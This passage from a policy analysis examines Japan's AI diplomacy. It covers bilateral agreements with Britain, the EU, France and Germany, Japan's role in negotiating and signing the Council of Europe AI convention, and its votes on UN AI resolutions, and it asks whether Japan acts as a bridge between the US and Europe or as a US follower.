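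The group, an annual conference of parliamentarians, diplomats and business people, recommended that the Japanese and British governments engage jointly in Brussels, "as third country partners", on subjects that included AI standards. This is only advice from outside government, but under it Japan and Britain would both be outsiders trying to influence EU rules, and Japan would not be mediating between the EU and others, as the bridge reading suggests it does.

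The Japanese and British AI safety institutes work together in the international network of such institutes. Both countries have also accommodated US priorities by signing similar technology deals with the United States, though both are on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories.

### The European Union

Japan and the EU started a Digital Partnership in 2022. Ministers from both sides held its fourth council meeting in Brussels in 2026 and committed to conclude a "Cooperation Arrangement" on AI research, innovation and safety, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips*. They also welcomed an agreement on Japan's future association with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which should lead to more joint AI research.

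The EU and Japan made more concrete progress on data than on AI. The EU has an adequacy decision on Japan, a legally binding finding, which companies can rely on, that Japan protects privacy well enough for personal data to flow there from Europe without extra safeguards. The two sides had just finished talks on extending it to universities and research. The new steps on AI include nothing comparable, so a Japanese developer gets no credit under the EU's AI Act for following Japan's guidelines.

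### France and Germany

Takaichi and Macron issued their joint statement on AI in Tokyo on 1 April 2026. The full text, *人工知能（AI）分野における協力に関する日仏共同声明* from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, has three parts, on safety and governance, on economic security and research, and on helping other countries build AI capabilities.

In the second part, the leaders called for more diverse AI models, particularly multilingual ones, and for supply chains with a range of partners and suppliers. They agreed to examine both countries' strengths and weaknesses along the AI value chain. They also welcomed a memorandum between Sakana AI and the Current AI foundation that should help bring AI products to third countries.

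It isn't clear whose technology they want to depend on less. Seo (2026), citing the Nikkei newspaper, reported a few days before the summit that cooperation on dual-use (civilian and military) AI was meant to reduce dependence on China. But using more suppliers would also reduce dependence on the United States.

The first High-Level Dialogue under the statement took place in Paris on 19 June, a week after the American order on Anthropic's models. Officials discussed "ensuring the national capabilities to continue operating AI by themselves", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry does not connect the discussion with the order, and the policy predates the order, since the April statement already called for stronger national capabilities. The order may well have made the subject more pressing. Sakana AI, SoftBank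 and three other Japanese companies joined five French ones for a second session. The governments agreed to continue the talks but announced no joint project.

The two countries' digital ministries met in Tokyo on 5 November for a separate and much older dialogue, for the first time in almost two years. The 2024 meeting had a general item on AI, under which the French explained their preparations for the AI Act. This time the item was "AI security". Japan reported on the Hiroshima AI Process and France on its work at the G7, but they announced no new agreement, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催* (2026).

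Germany is following the French model. Takaichi and Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed in Tokyo on 28 October 2026 to set up a Japan–Germany AI High-Level Dialogue and to coordinate on holding an AI summit in Japan, as News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework* reported. The AI talks have not settled older trade disputes. Around the same time, Japan's industry minister was complaining about European incentives for electric vehicles that could hurt Japanese carmakers.

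### One institute, two descriptions of its work

The American memorandum and the French statement both cover Japan AISI's cooperation with foreign institutes. Under the American memorandum, Japan AISI is to work with the United States on measurement methods and industry standards, and to improve understanding of advanced models "to drive continued AI adoption". Under the French statement, it is to do joint research with France on safety, security and evaluation to reduce the risks of developing and introducing AI.

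The work done under the agreements may differ less than their descriptions of it. A reliable test of whether a model can break into a bank's systems would help both a government that wants companies to trust AI and one worried about misuse. The agreements differ more in what else they cover. Takaichi and Macron called for international efforts on models with a high systemic impact, wording that recalls the AI Act's category of models with "systemic risk". They based their approach on the Hiroshima AI Process and welcomed the first UN dialogue on AI governance. The American memorandum has no equivalent to these points.

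Japan may have had more influence on the French text than on the American one. The leaders open the French text by calling AI an "era-defining general-purpose technology", and the same phrase opens the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*, from July 2026. Since Japan is the only country party to both, Japanese officials probably supplied the phrase. It is only a small sign of Japanese authorship, and it creates no commitments.

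### Bridge or follower

Japan agreed with the United States to promote an AI ecosystem led by the two countries, and five months later it agreed with France to diversify models and suppliers. These two aims are compatible in principle but could conflict in practice. A government in Asia or Africa that buys the full American and Japanese package would have less need for whatever Sakana AI and Current AI offer together.

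Those who see Japan as a follower of the United States would argue that it gave the US what it most wanted, on exports and technology protection, and that its texts with Europe did not harm US interests. When the US cut off access to two leading models, Japan asked for an explanation and waited. Those who see Japan as a bridge would reply that a mere follower had no reason to endorse a UN dialogue on AI governance so soon after Kratsios had rejected global governance while in Japan. In Ichikawa's version of the bridge view, Japan also talks to each side separately, so some difference between the texts is to be expected.

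The bilateral agreements do not show Japan bringing the United States and Europe closer together. Japan has compared voluntary guidelines with the Americans and separately made arrangements on data and research with the Europeans, but none of these texts gives it the job of reconciling American and European rules. Those who see Japan as a bridge between the two can fairly say that this work belongs in the G7, where Japan did get both sides to accept the Hiroshima code, but the bilateral record adds little to their case.

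Dependence on the United States explains more of the pattern than either reading does. Japan relies on American forces for its defence and on American companies for chips, cloud computing and the strongest models. It therefore has good reason to accept Washington's wording on exports and technology protection and to look for other suppliers, and it has done both. But that search is at an early stage, and Japanese banks still need the US government's permission to test their defences against the most capable models.

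## The Council of Europe convention and the UN resolutions

Japan signed the first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, in February 2025. As of late October 2026, Japan had not ratified the treaty and it was not yet in force, so it placed no duties on Japan. At the United Nations, Japan joined the consensus behind the General Assembly's three main resolutions on civilian AI, which are addressed to all member states but are not binding.

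### A seat without a vote

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Japan is one of its five observers, along with the United States, Canada, Mexico and the Holy See. Negotiations on the Council's AI treaty began in 2022, and Yoichi Iida of the communications ministry took part for Japan, according to slides from the Japanese consulate in Strasbourg, *欧州評議会AIに関する委員会（CAI）AI条約交渉の概要* (2023). Iida later chaired the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group.

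Observers could speak and comment on drafts, but only member states could vote. The European Commission negotiated for the EU's 27 countries, which make up more than half of the Council's members, so Japan could not have defeated it even with a vote. Japan had leverage because it might stay out of the convention. The need to keep Canada, Japan and the United States involved led to long bargaining with the Commission, according to the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*.

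Japan had also paid for seminars and publicity videos as part of the Council's work on AI between 2020 and 2022. In October 2023, Ema, Ichikawa and colleagues (2023), in *International Collaboration in AI Governance*, urged the government to do more with its position as the only Asian observer. The group, which included Habuka, wanted Japan to use its G7 chairmanship to promote the convention and so spread shared rules worldwide.

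### The dispute over private companies

Negotiators argued most about whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU wanted it to cover them by default and let each state opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and the companies working for them, with other companies covered only if a state opted in.

Japan, Canada and Britain sided with the United States, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study based partly on interviews about the negotiations. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* describes the same line-up. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, names Japan among the states that had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to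 companies. The talks reached a stalemate over this in January 2024.

Japan's conduct in the treaty negotiations is strong evidence against the reading of Japan as a bridge. Washington and Brussels disagreed openly over the treaty's wording, and Japan supported one side. According to Hoxtell, the Americans and the Commission dominated the talks. The drafting group's documents were classified, so Japan may have helped with the compromise in private, but the published accounts do not describe it doing so.

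Japan had its own reasons to want the opt-in, so the dispute is weaker evidence that it was following Washington. Japan had few AI laws, as Ema and colleagues pointed out, so an opt-out would have made it choose between regulating its companies and publicly exempting them from a human rights treaty. Japan and the other observers also wanted a treaty that many countries could join. Germany, France and several other EU members agreed that broad participation mattered more than an ambitious text.

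The opt-in side largely won, but the Commission secured a requirement that each state declare how it will deal with companies. A state that declines to apply the treaty's principles to companies must still address the risks they create by "other appropriate measures". The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, called the separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty to them in full.

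### What the treaty requires

The treaty obliges states to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. It sets principles, such as transparency, accountability, privacy and non-discrimination, and mostly lets each state decide how to meet them. The main duties are more specific, according to the Council of Europe:

- States must assess the risks and effects of AI systems repeatedly and act to reduce the harm they find.
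- They must document the systems well enough for affected people to challenge decisions made with them.
- People must be able to complain to a competent authority, and must be told when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a person.
- Authorities must be able to ban or suspend particular uses.

Each state also needs an independent and impartial oversight body with enough power, expertise and money to do its job, according to an outline by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2025), *人工知能と人権、民主主義及び法の支配に関する欧州評議会枠組条約（仮称）*. A Conference of the Parties will review how states apply the treaty and will make recommendations.

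The treaty excludes national defence and most research and development. States may also exempt activities that protect national security, provided they comply with international law. The United States had wanted to include security uses of AI, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join without accepting limits on those uses. EU governments refused to give the Commission a mandate for this, and the Americans gave way.

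### Signed but not ratified

Japan and Canada signed the convention in Paris on 11 February 2025 (Council of Europe, 2025). Eleven others had signed before them, including the United States, which signed under Biden on the day the treaty opened for signature in September 2024. By the time Japan signed, Trump had been back in office for three weeks and was turning against international AI rules. Japan's signature shows some independence from him, but it was hardly an act of defiance, since the United States had not withdrawn its own signature.

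Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate the treaty, but only five of them have signed it: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026 and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. Neither Japan nor any other individual state had ratified the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) also describes the EU as the first party.

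Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the waiting period would delay entry into force until 1 April 2027.

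Japan is therefore no slower than anyone else, and its earlier dealings with the Council suggest that it can still join after a long delay. It became a party to the Council's cybercrime convention in 2012, eleven years after that treaty opened for signature. It moved faster on a later protocol to the same convention, which it signed in May 2022 and its parliament approved a year later. By October 2026, Japan had gone 20 months without ratifying the AI convention, which looks more like low priority than refusal.

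Delaying ratification limits Japan's ability to bring other countries into AI governance. States that did not help negotiate the treaty, such as India and Indonesia, can join only by invitation once it is in force, and the existing parties must agree unanimously, according to a Council of Europe (2025) note on the procedure. Japan, currently a signatory, would have to become a party before it could argue for its partners in the Friends Group or block a candidate. It would then have to contribute to the treaty's monitoring budget, as all non-member parties must.

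### Whether Japan would need new law

Japan could probably ratify without a new law regulating AI companies. The treaty lets states "adopt or maintain" measures against risks, so existing rules can count, and it lets them assign oversight to an existing body. The Strasbourg consulate had already noted that not every clause of the 2023 draft called for new legislation. Ema and colleagues were less sure at the time, and found it hard to tell whether many of the provisions did.

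The declarations on companies show how much room Japan has. Three parties or signatories had made one by October 2026, according to Overheid.nl:

| | How it will deal with private companies |
|---|---|
| EU | Apply the treaty's principles and obligations through the AI Act |
| Norway | Apply the treaty's principles and obligations |
| Ukraine | Take other appropriate measures |

Japan had not declared its choice. Ukraine's option would suit Japan best, because it could point to its 2025 AI law, its business guidelines and its existing laws on matters such as privacy. The Conference of the Parties could discuss whether mostly voluntary guidance is "appropriate", but it can only make recommendations.

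The government's own use of AI is likely to be harder to bring into line with the treaty, which covers public authorities whatever a state declares about companies. Officials would have to keep usable records, assess risks and give people a way to complain. Japan would also need a body to supervise the government independently. The cabinet-level AI Strategic Headquarters is a poor candidate, but the privacy regulator could plausibly take on part of the work. In 2023, Ema and colleagues wanted the government to start on this question immediately and to appoint experts who would stay in their posts long enough for foreign counterparts to know them.

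### Japan's record at the UN

The General Assembly gives all 193 UN members a vote, but its resolutions are only recommendations. The table covers the main ones on AI.

| Resolution | Led by | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | United States | Joined the consensus | Main sponsor |
| Building AI capacity, July 2024 | China | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |
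| Military AI, December 2024 | Netherlands and South Korea | Did not vote against | Voted for |
| Scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain | Joined the consensus | Did not call for a vote |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Austria | Did not vote against | Voted against |

The Assembly adopted the three civilian texts without a vote, so joining the consensus means only that Japan did not break it. A state that did not vote against one of the two military texts may have voted for it, abstained or been absent. Confirming whether Japan co-sponsored any of the five texts or voted for either military one would require the UN's sponsor lists and roll calls.

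Co-sponsorship is normally a stronger sign of support, but it is less informative for the two 2024 resolutions on civilian AI because more than 120 states co-sponsored the American one and more than 140 the Chinese one. The United States and China were competing for support among developing countries, but each accepted the other's text, so Japan did not need to choose between them.

The August 2025 resolution created two institutions that cannot make binding rules. States had agreed on both in principle a year earlier, in the Global Digital Compact. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments meet in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session is scheduled for Geneva in July 2026.

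### Where Japan and the United States parted

Japan and the United States have differed most clearly since the United States turned against the UN's work on AI. In December 2025 the United States voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons, which it had supported a year earlier. Japan did not vote against it. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the scientific panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so any Japanese expert among them would not represent the Japanese government. Japan's support for the Global Dialogue is better documented, since Takaichi welcomed it in her April 2026 statement with Macron.

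A similar split appeared at the G20. South Africa hosted ministerial meetings on the digital economy and AI in Cape Town in September 2025. Opposition from the United States and others kept the ministers from issuing declarations, so South Africa published chair's statements instead, according to a briefing by Iida (2025), *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況*. Japan sent officials from two ministries and its Digital Agency. They praised South Africa for drawing together a subject that crosses many fields and borders, and presented the Hiroshima AI Process and Japan's AI law. A year later, Japan also attended the G20 meeting in the United States where ministers called for less regulation.

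The contrast was sharpest on 22 September 2026, when Trump and Takaichi both addressed the General Assembly. Trump said he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI (Japan Today, *AI leaders warn U.N. of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Takaichi said Japan intended to strengthen cooperation on AI and hold a summit on it (Japan Today, *Takaichi voices support for ICC, rule of law in 1st U.N. speech*).

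Takaichi did not challenge Trump's position, and another part of her speech suggests that this was deliberate. The United States had imposed sanctions on Tomoko Akane, the Japanese president of the International Criminal Court. Takaichi said she supported the court but avoided criticising the sanctions directly. Japan seems to take much the same approach to AI, supporting institutions that the United States attacks while trying to avoid a dispute with it over them.

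France convened a Security Council meeting on AI the next day. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for international cooperation, and Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, described the dangers as "real and imminent". Japan was not a member of the Council in 2026, so the meeting provides little evidence of its position. In her speech the day before, Takaichi had called for more permanent and non-permanent seats on the Council.

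### How much these positions cost

A sceptic would say that these commitments have required almost nothing of Japan. The treaty it signed is not in force, and Japan helped secure terms that let it keep its domestic rules on companies largely as they are. At the UN, it accepted recommendations that nearly everyone else accepted too. This fits the view that Japan brings countries together around undemanding texts, although others did most of the convening in these cases.

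The sceptic is right about the legal burden but overlooks the political risk. Supporting the Global Dialogue was unremarkable in 2024, when the United States accepted the Global Digital Compact. It became more politically significant in 2026, after Kratsios had rejected global AI governance and the United States had voted against the panel's membership. Japan depends heavily on the United States, so even mild support for an institution that Washington opposes carries some risk. That risk is limited because most other American allies took the same position.

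Staying in these forums also keeps Japan's access to other governments, including China and the many developing countries outside the Friends Group, which take part in the Global Dialogue. That access is useful only if Japan acts on it. Japan helped to change the treaty in Strasbourg by threatening not to join, but there is little sign so far that it has changed the wording of a UN text on AI. In Cape Town, its officials spent much of their time presenting Japan's own programmes.
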